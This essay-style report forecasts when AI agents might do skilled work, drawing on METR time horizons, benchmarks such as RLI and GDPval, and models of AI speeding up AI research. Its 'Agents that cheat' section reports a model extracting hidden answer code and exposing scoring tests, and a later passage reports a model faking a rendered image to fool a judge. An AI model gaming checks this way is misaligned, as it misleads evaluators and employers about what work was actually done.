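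The mismatch probably arises because tasks of the same length differ in how hard they are for AI. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had a 50% chance of success on every task, all six runs would have succeeded on fewer than 2% of the tasks. Much of the failure therefore comes from particular tasks that the agent cannot do, rather than from chance errors that could happen at any minute.

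If an agent reliably handles a recognisable kind of three-hour task, an employer can hand over that kind of task now, even though the agent's average success rate at that length is poor. Running the agent again could help if it failed at a constant rate, but not with tasks at which it always fails. A worker-level agent has to do most of a job, so if a job included many such tasks, the employer would still need a person in the role.

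### Dates for a work month and a work year

Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is a reasonable starting point for a projection, because METR measured it on the same set of tasks as the models just before it. A work month is 167 hours, which is 54 times 3.1 hours, or 5.75 doublings. A work year of 2,000 hours is 645 times as long, or 9.3 doublings. Counting from May 2026, when METR published the result, gives these dates:

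| Doubling time | Work month at 80% | Work year at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | spring 2028 | mid-2029 |
| 7 months | autumn 2029 | autumn 2031 |
| 14 months | early 2033 | spring 2037 |

All six dates fall before 2040, even those that assume growth at half the long-run rate. The horizon would stay below a work year until 2040 only if the doubling time averaged more than about 17 months, and below a work month only if it averaged more than 28 months.

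Requiring 99% reliability instead of 80% delays the projected dates by only two to three and a half years, if the doubling time is seven months. The 99% horizon is between four and six doublings behind the 80% horizon, depending on whether Ord's model or the logistic curve is more accurate. The calculation assumes that the 50%, 80% and 99% horizons grow at the same rate. METR has found very similar trends at 50% and 80%, and expects the same at higher levels.

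Malo and colleagues fitted trend lines to many models instead of starting from one. To estimate the uncertainty, they refitted the line to 10,000 random samples of the models. With data from 2023 onwards, the 50% horizon reaches a work month around September 2027, and the middle 90% of the refitted lines reach it between April 2027 and February 2028. With data from 2019, the date is November 2028. At 80% success, the two fits reach a work month between September 2028 and August 2030, and a work year between January 2030 and August 2032.

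The ten-month interval for the work month is misleadingly narrow. Resampling accounts for which models happen to be in the data, but not for errors in the tasks or the chance that the trend will change. To test how much a change in trend could matter, Malo and colleagues fitted the line only to models released before February 2025 and compared its predictions with later results. All eight later frontier models had longer 50% horizons than the line predicted, typically 3.6 times as long. That is nearly two doublings, or about a year of progress at the old rate. Because this extrapolation was off by about a year within fifteen months, one that covers thirteen years could be off by much more, in either direction.

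Reaching a 167-hour horizon also wouldn't mean that an agent could do a month of someone's job, because METR's tasks require no knowledge of a particular employer and little interaction with other people. But many jobs contain few single tasks that take a month, so agents could do much of the work in those jobs before they reach that horizon.

### If computing power grows more slowly

The 14-month row in the table shows what would happen if growth in task length fell to half its long-run rate. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect such a fall if growth in compute also halves.

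They assume that the horizon depends on effective compute, A × C, where C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency depends in turn on E, the compute that developers use for experiments. Ideas may also become harder to find as the easy ones run out. In symbols,

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

where λ measures how much experiments help and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Over time, the growth rate of A in this equation settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If training compute and experimental compute both grow at a rate g, the growth rate of the horizon is

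γ · (1 + λ/β) · g

where γ is the percentage rise in the horizon from a 1% rise in effective compute. As long as γ stays constant, halving g halves the growth of the horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues put γ at about 0.45 and take λ/β to be about 0.95, based on earlier work on OpenAI. These values imply that the horizon grows almost 90% as fast as compute. This agrees well with OpenAI's history, in which the two have grown at nearly the same rate.

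To test whether γ is constant, the researchers used several sizes of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because models within each family differ in training compute but not in method. They inferred most of the horizons from scores on other benchmarks and measured the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. On logarithmic scales, the relationship between compute and horizon was nearly a straight line over about four orders of magnitude of compute. After they allowed each family and benchmark its own starting level, one common slope explained 91% of the remaining variation. Correcting for models whose size did not suit the amount of training data raised that to 95%.

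The largest models still fell slightly below the line, though Whitfill and colleagues do not call the evidence decisive. The shortfall matters for the dates because, if γ shrinks as compute grows, a slowdown delays a one-week horizon at 50% success by seven years instead of two.

The main forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its spending, in which growth in compute slows after about 2028. An agent with a one-month horizon at 50% success then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the delay is seven years. The 80% horizon always trails the 50% horizon, so without the slowdown it would reach one month no earlier than 2029, and with the slowdown no earlier than about 2036. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown begins.

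These dates start from too short a time horizon. They rest on data up to 2025 and a seven-month doubling time, and the horizon has since grown faster. It was 17.4 hours in April 2026. Even if it doubles only every seven months from there, it will reach one work month at a 50% success rate in early 2028, about a year before the 2029 date that Whitfill and colleagues derive from the uninterrupted trend.

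Suppose the 80% horizon doubles every seven months from the newer starting point until the end of 2028, when limits on chip production cut growth in compute from 3x to 1.56x a year. Under their proportional rule, the doubling time then lengthens to about 17 months, and the 80% horizon reaches a work month in late 2030 and a work year in early 2036. If compute for the leading models had been growing at 5x a year instead of 3x, the doubling time would lengthen to about 25 months, and the horizon would reach a work year in spring 2039. In both cases, most of the time before 2040 has passed by then. If the horizon instead doubles every four months until 2029, and the slowdown to 1.56x starts from 3x, it reaches a work year in 2030.

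All of this assumes that AI does not speed up its own development. The equation for efficiency includes only experiments, so extra researchers, human or AI, add nothing. Whitfill and colleagues tried adding human researchers to the equation and found that halving compute growth would then reduce horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. They did not add AI researchers, and they say that their model holds only until AI research labour can drive progress by itself.

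That assumption is already in dispute. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes an 11-week METR investigation which concluded that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI helping with the research and found that extra compute was not the cause. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence from the public report. But Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. If METR is right, the growth of the horizon depends less on growth in compute than it did between 2019 and 2025.

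### Few long tasks and uncertain human times

METR enlarged its task set to 228 tasks in January 2026, but only 31 of them took eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the others. The results for the best models therefore depend on a small number of long tasks, most of which nobody has timed. METR's David Rein, whom Lee quotes, wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

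This noise has only a limited effect on a forecast of the 2030s. The top of that interval is 13 times the bottom, or 3.7 doublings, which is 15 months of progress at a four-month doubling time and 26 months at a seven-month one. But the noise also makes it hard to tell whether growth has recently accelerated, and any date beyond 2030 depends more on the doubling time than on the starting point.

Errors in the human times could be larger. Witkin objects that METR based its results on a very small and biased sample, drawn from its researchers' own peers. METR thinks its times are probably too long, because its testers lacked the background knowledge of someone who does the work every day. Naam mentions an estimate that a specialist could be up to ten times faster. But the times for the hardest tasks may be too short, because METR leaves failed and abandoned attempts out of its averages.

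If every task takes a specialist a tenth of the recorded time, all the horizons shrink by a factor of ten but their growth rate stays the same. The projected dates then move later by 3.3 doublings, or about two years on the seven-month trend. The growth rate would be wrong only if the error were greater for long tasks than for short ones, which is possible because the times for most of the long tasks are estimates.

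### Agents that cheat

Scoring is automatic, so an agent can sometimes pass a task without doing the work. In June 2026 METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffolding. On one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. On others its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that exposed the tests METR would use to score it.

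The horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol depends heavily on how METR scores the runs in which the model cheated. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do, but counting them as failures may make the horizon too short, because the model might have solved some of the tasks without cheating. METR's reviewers can inspect suspicious runs, but they can rescore only those in which they detect cheating. As models get better at finding loopholes, measured horizons become less certain, even when the models also get better at the work.

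Cheating is a problem for wide deployment as well as for measurement. If an agent can satisfy a checking program without doing the job, an employer would have to pay someone to inspect its work.

### The claim that growth will be faster than exponential

Some forecasters expect each doubling to take less time than the one before. They argue that an agent able to complete a six-month project may already have nearly all the skills needed for a one-year project, such as planning, noticing mistakes and changing course. Moving from one-minute to two-minute tasks might require more new skills. An agent that could correct all its own mistakes would have no upper limit on the length of tasks it could complete.

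If the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the 80% horizon reaches a work year by about June 2028, a year earlier than with a constant doubling time. Infinitely many such doublings would mathematically take only 40 months in total, so the projected horizon becomes infinite in September 2029.

Kwa and colleagues compared how well several curves fit the results for models released up to March 2025. A plain exponential fitted far better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The eight models that later beat the older trend are some evidence of acceleration, but a single jump caused by reinforcement learning would produce the same pattern. METR also sees no sign of the levelling-off that an S-shaped curve would eventually show, though it warns that such a curve looks like an exponential in its early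 stages. The data do not yet justify projecting either continued acceleration or a ceiling.

### Clean tasks, mostly in software

The objection that changes the dates most is that METR's tasks are much tidier than most paid work. They are scored automatically, which leaves little room for judgement. Agents do not have to cooperate or compete with anyone, they seldom have to conserve a limited resource, and a single mistake rarely has serious consequences. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on the messier tasks in their own set. METR later found that agents performed substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when a program scored it.

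Newsroom America reports the same weakness in METR's November update. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning favours checkable tasks, so growth on those tasks may overstate progress on work that depends on judgement.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. Horizons grew exponentially there too, but from very different levels. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A hundredfold increase would take 6.6 doublings, or nearly four years at the seven-month rate.

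Developers have begun to publish figures for their own research work, which is messier than METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Naam calculates from such data that the 80% horizon is about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, the latter after adjusting for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and faulty tools. He estimates that OpenAI's agents would have a horizon 33 times as long on METR's tasks, or almost nine hours.

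Starting from 16 minutes in October 2026 changes the projection considerably. A work month is now 9.3 doublings away and a work year 12.9.

| Doubling time | Work month at 80%, from 16 minutes | Work year at 80%, from 16 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | late 2029 | early 2031 |
| 7 months | spring 2032 | spring 2034 |
| 14 months | summer 2037 | autumn 2041 |

To reach a work year before 2040 from this lower level, the horizon must double at least every 12 months, compared with every 17 months on METR's tasks. The seven-month trend is still easily fast enough, but half that rate, a doubling every 14 months, is not.

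Naam also argues that real-world horizons are growing much more slowly than the benchmark, and he finds that the gap at 80% success widened between June and October. OpenAI's figures look better at lower success rates. Its agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 35% of tasks twice as long by October, so the horizon at that level of reliability more than doubled in seven months. A few months of estimates from one company are not enough to establish the growth rate. Success also varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that runs finished models, so agents may take over the easier parts of a skilled job years before they can do most of it.

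## How agents do on real paid work

METR's tasks are tidy and mostly technical. Other researchers have tested agents on jobs that clients had paid for, or on tasks that professionals wrote from their own work. The best scores range from 12% on one of these tests to more than 70% on another, so no single score shows what share of skilled work agents can now do.

### Freelance projects that a client would accept

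The Remote Labor Index (RLI) consists of 240 projects that people had already completed. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected most of them by buying past work from experienced freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. Each project comes with a brief, the necessary files and the professional's finished work. One brief is for an animated advertisement for a tree-care company, and another is for a new version of a client's engagement ring. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very large projects raise the averages to 29 hours and $633.

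An agent receives the brief and the files and produces its own version. Three evaluators compare it with the professional's work and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned job. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which the agent's version is at least as good as the professional's. Evaluators agreed with each other 94% of the time.

When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, which came to six projects. Those six were worth $1,720 of the roughly $144,000 total, so they were cheaper than average. Across all the agents, evaluators found poor quality in 46% of deliverables, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. In one typical failure, an agent produced an eight-second video for a client who had asked for eight minutes.

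The best score has since risen to 15.8%, or 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved that score, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Fable 5 was still first on the public leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, in late July 2026.

A percentage cannot grow exponentially for long, so it is better to extrapolate the odds, p/(1 − p), where p is the automation rate. The odds rose from 0.026 to 0.188 in about eight months, doubling every 2.8 months. If they kept doubling at that pace, the automation rate would reach 50% early in 2027 and 90% that autumn. At a quarter of that pace, it would reach 90% in 2031.

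Those dates are very uncertain. With only 240 projects, sampling error alone means the true rate could be from 1% to 5% at the start and from 12% to 21% in the latest result. The remaining projects may also be harder than the ones agents already complete.

The test conditions improved as well. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, report that agents in the first round had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. In the latest round they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would. The leaderboard lists no model under both sets of conditions, so we can't tell how much of the sixfold rise came from the better conditions. Under the newer conditions, Fable 5 still scored almost twice as high as Opus 4.8, but it had three times the budget per project.

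### Office tasks compared with an expert's work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of occupations, with 44 drawn from the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all, and OpenAI published 220 of them. The tasks take people about seven hours on average. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a quotation that meets international standards.

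Experts then compare the model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and pick the better one or call it a tie. At launch the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. By February 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties). The odds of a win or tie roughly tripled in less than five months. Patwardhan and colleagues had described earlier progress as roughly linear, and there is little room left to improve on a score this high.

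High scores on the public tasks may also overstate the models' ability. Mercor, a company that sells expert-made tests and training data, wrote new tasks in the style of GDPval and kept them private. Claude Opus 5 scored 85.6% on the public set and 62.9% on the private one. The other four leading models scored 13 to 27 points lower on the private set. The new tasks may be harder, or developers may have tuned their models to the public ones. Fable 5 had the lowest public score of the five and the highest private score, which is easier to explain by tuning than by difficulty alone.

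OpenAI has now built GDPval v2, with longer assignments in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on this version than the previous Astra model. OpenAI runs the test internally, so outsiders cannot check the result.

### Long jobs at a computer desktop

Much office work consists of moving information between programs. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by Yuan and colleagues, tests agents on this kind of work with 108 professional workflows on a working desktop. The median workflow takes a person about 1.6 hours. The agent must click and type in several applications, some of them specialised, and a program then checks the computer's final state. In some tasks the agent also needs information or permission from a user, who is played by a language model (*LongHorizon-Harness*, 2026).

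At the launch in June 2026, the headline score was 20.6% of tasks fully completed. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) attributes the failures to agents losing track of constraints, forgetting information from earlier steps, missing changes that the screen does not show and failing to check their results.

Later scores are much higher. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company's September 2026 model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, at roughly 40 minutes per task, and that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7%, at roughly 75 minutes. A threefold jump in ability between the two sets of results is implausible, because METR was already testing GPT-5.6 Sol in the month the benchmark launched. OpenAI probably gives credit for partly finished tasks, which OSWorld 2.0 reports as a separate score. The only fair comparison is between OpenAI's own two figures, which show a gain of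 seven points in about three months.

### Open-ended research and an organisation's own work

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), by Kirgis and colleagues, tested agents on open-ended research, where the researcher starts with a question that has no known answer and has to decide what would count as one. The two questions came from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents could not look up the results. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the researchers who wrote the papers graded their work.

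The agents did all of the engineering without human help, but they made little progress on the research questions, and the original authors rejected both results. Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, and authors may judge an approach harshly when it differs from their own. It is still informative that the agents did better at engineering than at research judgement, because forecasts of very fast progress often assume that agents will soon do AI research by themselves.

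Epoch AI ran a similar test with more ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks that Epoch's own staff do. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's capability index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. This November 2026 result is among the most recent evidence, though it comes from one small research organisation.

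### Why the scores differ so much

Brand and Burnham also examined APEX-Agents, a Mercor test with tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. The tasks are short, but the agent has to find the relevant files among many irrelevant ones, so the test fills a useful gap between the other tests.

| Test | Typical human time | What the agent starts with | What counts as success | Score at launch | Latest score |
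|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 11.5 hours (median) | A brief and the necessary files | A client would accept the work | 2.5% | 15.8% (July 2026) |
| GDPval | 7 hours (mean) | A prompt and the necessary files | An expert prefers it or calls it a tie | 47.6% | 74% (February 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | 2 hours (mean) | A prompt and a cluttered file system | An AI judge ticks off a list of required facts | not compared here | 30% (February 2026) |
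| OSWorld 2.0 | 1.6 hours (median) | A desktop with several applications | The agent completes the whole task | 20.6% | 72.6%, probably with partial credit (September 2026) |
| Kirgis and colleagues | a research project | An open question | The original authors accept the answer | 0 of 2 | no later test |

How long a task takes people is a surprisingly poor guide to whether agents can do it. GDPval's tasks take people more than three times as long as those in APEX-Agents, yet models score far higher on GDPval. Within the RLI, the Center for AI Safety found that agents succeeded at least as often on projects that had taken people longer. Agents can finish illustration or coding in minutes that would take a person hours, but they cannot reliably transcribe music or test a fast-moving game, which a professional does quickly. METR's method assumes that tasks get harder for agents as they take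 people longer. That assumption holds for software but not across freelance work as a whole, so a projected time horizon cannot be used to date when agents will be able to do remote work in general.

The form of the output matters more. GDPval tasks mostly require documents and spreadsheets, while the RLI has more video, architecture and three-dimensional design. An agent can check a report by rereading it, but to check a building design it must open the model in the right program, turn it around and notice that a wall is missing. Many RLI failures came from agents that could not inspect and correct their work in this way.

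GDPval tasks come with all the material the agent needs and nothing else, while APEX-Agents tasks include the kind of clutter found in a consultant's shared folder, such as duplicates, abandoned drafts and other clients' documents. APEX-Agents also revised its tasks to make them harder for models.

Partial credit can greatly raise a score. Suppose every task had five independent requirements and an agent met each one 73% of the time. It would earn 73% in partial credit but finish only 0.73⁵, or about 21%, of the tasks. The example is invented, but it shows how OSWorld 2.0 could produce scores of 20.6% and 72.6% for agents of similar ability. Employers usually care about the lower figure, since someone has to find and finish whatever the agent left undone.

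Scores also depend on whether a human or an AI judges the work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the RLI and tuned it until it agreed with human evaluators about older models. The AI judge then put GPT-5.5's automation rate at 17.9%, while human evaluators put it at 6.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom. Its 3D model was crude and misshapen, but a judge had to open the file to notice. Scores from AI judges may therefore rise faster than the quality of the work, particularly for visual projects.

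Finally, a benchmark's makers decide which work to include. For *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) picked 11 fields in which they expect AI to be most profitable, including chip design, biology and quantitative trading. The best model scored 12% at the start of November 2026. They designed the test to be hard, so a low score was likely, but it shows that agents are still far from handling the most valuable specialist work.

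### What an acceptable result costs

A worker-level agent also has to be affordable. In the latest RLI round, Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on a project and the other agents up to $50. If Fable 5 used its whole budget every time and succeeded on 15.8% of projects, each acceptable result would cost about $950. The same calculation gives $600 for Opus 4.8, while the professionals charged $633 on average. Real costs are lower because most projects finish below the limit, but the client would also have to pay someone to pick out the acceptable results.

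*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) argues that many tasks are not valuable enough to justify paying for Claude Fable 5.2. But prices can fall quickly. IBTimes UK reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points, at about 5% of the cost per task, on Agents' Last Exam, another test of professional computer work. A cost difference that large between two current models suggests that cost will delay agents that match skilled workers less than missing abilities will.

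### The parts of a job that no test covers

The RLI leaves out work with a team, such as project management, and work that depends on contact with the client, such as tutoring. It also excludes jobs whose results can't be judged on delivery, such as a plan to improve a website's search ranking.

A more basic limit of both GDPval and APEX-Agents is that the agent gets one fixed instruction and hands in one result. An employee asks what the manager really wants, shows a draft, and learns halfway through that the budget has changed. OSWorld 2.0 covers a small part of this with a simulated user that can answer questions and grant permission, but does not have conflicting priorities or change its mind.

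The agent also isn't responsible for its work in any test. A professional who sends a client a faked drawing may lose the client or be sued, so an employer has some reason to trust a professional's unchecked work. An employer who uses agents has to take on that risk or pay a person to review the output.

Brand and Burnham conclude that agents that mastered all three tests they studied would change office jobs more than replace them. Workers would spend less time producing things and more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers already do.

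### The argument from messy work and missing learning

The strongest argument for a date after 2040 is that reinforcement learning works best on tasks that can be checked automatically, and most skilled work is hard to check that way. Its aims are vague, and doing it well depends on knowing the employer's customers, systems and past mistakes. Scores on checkable tasks could therefore keep rising for years without agents getting much closer to doing whole jobs.

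The second part of the argument is that a language model doesn't improve with practice as an employee does, because its parameters stay fixed after training. It lacks *continual learning*, the ability to keep acquiring skills and knowledge during use. In a 2025 essay, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, gave this as his main reason for not expecting AGI soon. He argues that people are useful mainly because they build up context and learn from their failures, which an agent that starts afresh each day cannot do. Developers can let agents keep notes, but Patel compares that to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written advice. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also counts continual learning and memory among the abilities current systems lack.

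The test results support only some of this. GDPval consists largely of writing and research that no program can mark, and models now match or beat experts on most of it. When RLI launched, the projects that agents completed successfully were mostly creative, such as logos and sound effects. Agents can therefore do well on work that takes human judgement to assess, as long as the brief is clear. They fail much more often when they have to work out what the problem is or check a complicated product themselves. The results from Kirgis and colleagues and from Hong fit that pattern.

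Every benchmark in the table starts each task afresh, so none of them tests continual learning, and good scores cannot refute Patel's argument. An agent might manage with long notes and access to a company's records in jobs where most of the knowledge is already written down, but it would struggle where experienced staff rely on habits they have never put into words.

### Whether messier work is improving as fast

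People who expect an earlier date reply that agents start out worse at messy work but improve at it about as fast as at other work. As with time horizons, a lower starting point would delay the date much less than slower improvement would. METR's original study gives some support for similar rates of improvement, because agents improved about as quickly on its messier tasks as on the others, though even the messier tasks are fairly neat.

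The RLI and GDPval can be used for a rough test of the reply on paid work, since both appeared in autumn 2025 and both had new scores by February 2026. Over those months, the odds of success roughly tripled on the tidier GDPval tasks and rose by a factor of 1.7 on the RLI, from six successful projects to ten. A difference of four projects could easily be luck, so the figures are consistent with the RLI odds growing either as fast as the GDPval odds or more slowly. Growth on the RLI then sped up sharply, but under better test conditions.

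There is no trend for the least defined work, because Kirgis and colleagues ran their test only in 2026 and neither they nor Hong has an earlier score for comparison. The claim of similar growth is therefore plausible for commissioned projects with a clear brief, but untested for jobs in which the worker has to decide what needs doing.

If continual learning does need a research breakthrough, the date depends on when someone makes it, and existing trends offer little guidance. A breakthrough with a 5% chance of arriving in any year would have a 49% chance of arriving between the end of 2026 and the end of 2039. At 10% a year, the chance would be 75%. If employers then needed five years to adopt the resulting agents, the chances of wide use by 2040 would fall to 34% and 57%. Nobody knows the true yearly rate, but in his 2025 essay Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn white-collar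 jobs as easily as people do.

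## Models in which AI speeds up AI research

The projections so far assume that people do AI research, at a pace that depends on staff numbers and computing power. AI developers now give part of that work to their own agents. If the agents speed it up, better AI arrives sooner and can speed up the next round of research even more. The earliest forecasts for AI that outperforms experts depend on this feedback, while many forecasts for dates in the 2030s do not.

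### The loop and the condition for acceleration

A research team thinks of a change to a training method, writes the code, trains a small model to test it, and keeps the change if the model improves. Agents already write much of the code. With more code and more tests, the team finds better algorithms sooner, so the same chips yield a more capable model. That model then does more of the research for its successor.

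This is usually called *recursive self-improvement*, but people disagree about how strong the feedback has to be for the term to apply. Two of the nine people who wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* found, in a note for METR (2026), that some writers use the term for any feedback at all. Others reserve it for growth faster than exponential, or for AI that develops its successors without human help. Developers already have some feedback, and the forecasts depend on whether it is strong enough to sustain an acceleration.

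Whitfill and colleagues' equation for algorithmic efficiency, A, counted only the compute used for experiments. With R, total research effort, in its place, the equation becomes

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · R^λ

where λ now measures the benefit of extra effort and β still measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research, so R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), and progress accelerates only if

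λ/β > 1

The ratio λ/β is the return to research effort, roughly the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. If β is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months, then with a ratio of 1.2 the second doubling takes 5.2 months and the eleventh about six weeks. With a ratio of 0.8, the second takes 6.9 months and the eleventh two years. Progress slows in the second case, even though AI does all the research, because ideas get harder to find faster than the supply of researchers grows.

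Whitfill and colleagues used a value of about 0.95, which is so close to 1 that a small error would reverse the answer. They also took this value from data on experiments, not on extra researchers.

### Why scarce compute can stop it

Speeding up one part of a job has a limited effect on the whole. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times faster. The job then takes 0.5 + 0.5/10 = 0.55 of the original time, so output rises to 1/0.55 ≈ 1.8 times its original level. Even if coding took no time, output would only double.

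Experiments can limit a whole company in the same way, because researchers cannot tell from reasoning alone which ideas will work. Let research effort combine labour, L, and compute for experiments, E:

R = L^α · E^(1−α)

If the number of chips is fixed, E stays constant while labour grows with A, and the condition for acceleration becomes α · λ/β > 1. If labour and compute matter equally, α is 0.5 and λ/β must exceed 2. The formula still favours acceleration, because it assumes that enough extra labour can always make up for missing compute. If it can't, research effort has an upper limit, as in the coding example.

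*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily labour and compute can replace each other. They could do so fairly easily in one version of the analysis, but not in another, which assumed that useful experiments must grow with the size of the latest models. The result therefore depends on whether small experiments give reliable guidance about large models, and the data do not show whether they do.

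Better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, and good researchers waste fewer experiments. For the next few years, developers will have more chips each year. After 2028, limits on chip production may slow the growth of computing power, which would slow experiments too. A feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research would therefore have better conditions if it started before then.

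The METR note lists further causes that could make an acceleration fizzle out, including data shortages and AI that is good at some parts of research but not others. It does not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and it does not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. It describes its estimates of the loop's strength as very loose. The most important quantity is how much a more capable model raises the rate of algorithmic progress, and it is also the most uncertain.

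### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project has built the most detailed forecast in which AI speeds up AI research. Its model starts with trends in compute and in the number of human researchers. It adds the coding work of human engineers to that of agents, then combines the total with compute to estimate how many experiments a company can run. The value of those experiments depends on *research taste*, the skill of choosing what to test. Better experiments lead to better algorithms, which increase effective compute. This lets agents do more of the coding and choose experiments better.

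The first milestone is the automated coder, which a company would value more than all its human software engineers. To forecast when it will arrive, the modellers must decide how capable it has to be. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* uses three methods to do this, and each forecaster chooses how to weight them.

One method extrapolates METR's time horizon to the length the forecaster thinks an automated coder would need. Nobody knows that length, and the group doubts whether any finite horizon would be enough. The forecast also depends heavily on whether the horizon will grow faster than exponentially.

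The group gives most weight to *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the simple version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. If uplift is now u, an automated coder corresponds to U, and uplift minus 1 doubles every D months, the wait is

D · log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo's estimates in August 2026 were u = 2, U = 20 and D = 5. The wait is then 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which ends in May 2028.

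The starting value of uplift is uncertain. METR's study of developers found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4. If uplift were really 1.2 and the other two estimates were right, the automated coder would arrive in May 2029. If the doubling time were also twice as long, it would arrive early in 2032. Starting from 1.2, the date would fall after 2039 only if uplift minus 1 took at least two years to double.

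The remaining method uses revenue. The leading developer's annualised revenue has risen tenfold for every 15-point gain on Epoch's capability index, and the forecasters guess how much a company with an automated coder would earn. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices and on how many chips a company uses to serve customers.

All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same person chose the inputs for all three. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views.

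### From automated coder to AI better than experts

An automated coder removes the coding bottleneck, but people may still choose the experiments. In the next stage of the model, AI's research taste improves until it is better than the best human researchers'. The company then has a *superhuman AI researcher*, meaning that it would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters, assumes that a top researcher's taste is worth about four times the median researcher's.

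The last relevant milestone is *top-expert-dominating AI*, the group's definition of AGI. It is well beyond a worker-level agent, so worker-level agents should exist by then, and probably earlier.

The speed of this stage depends on assumptions that nobody has been able to test. In August the group added to the model the time developers need to train a new AI before they benefit from a better algorithm. This change made very fast progress less likely. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, also required the stage to take at least six months in a quarter of his simulations, to allow for delays the model leaves out.

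### How the medians moved during 2026

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, brought their dates forward in April. The August update moved them again.

| Forecast published | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 | none |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | none |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

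The dates are medians for the automated coder. The April change came mainly from METR's enlarged test and from new models that stayed on its faster trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also revised his judgement of what an automated coder needs, lowering the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

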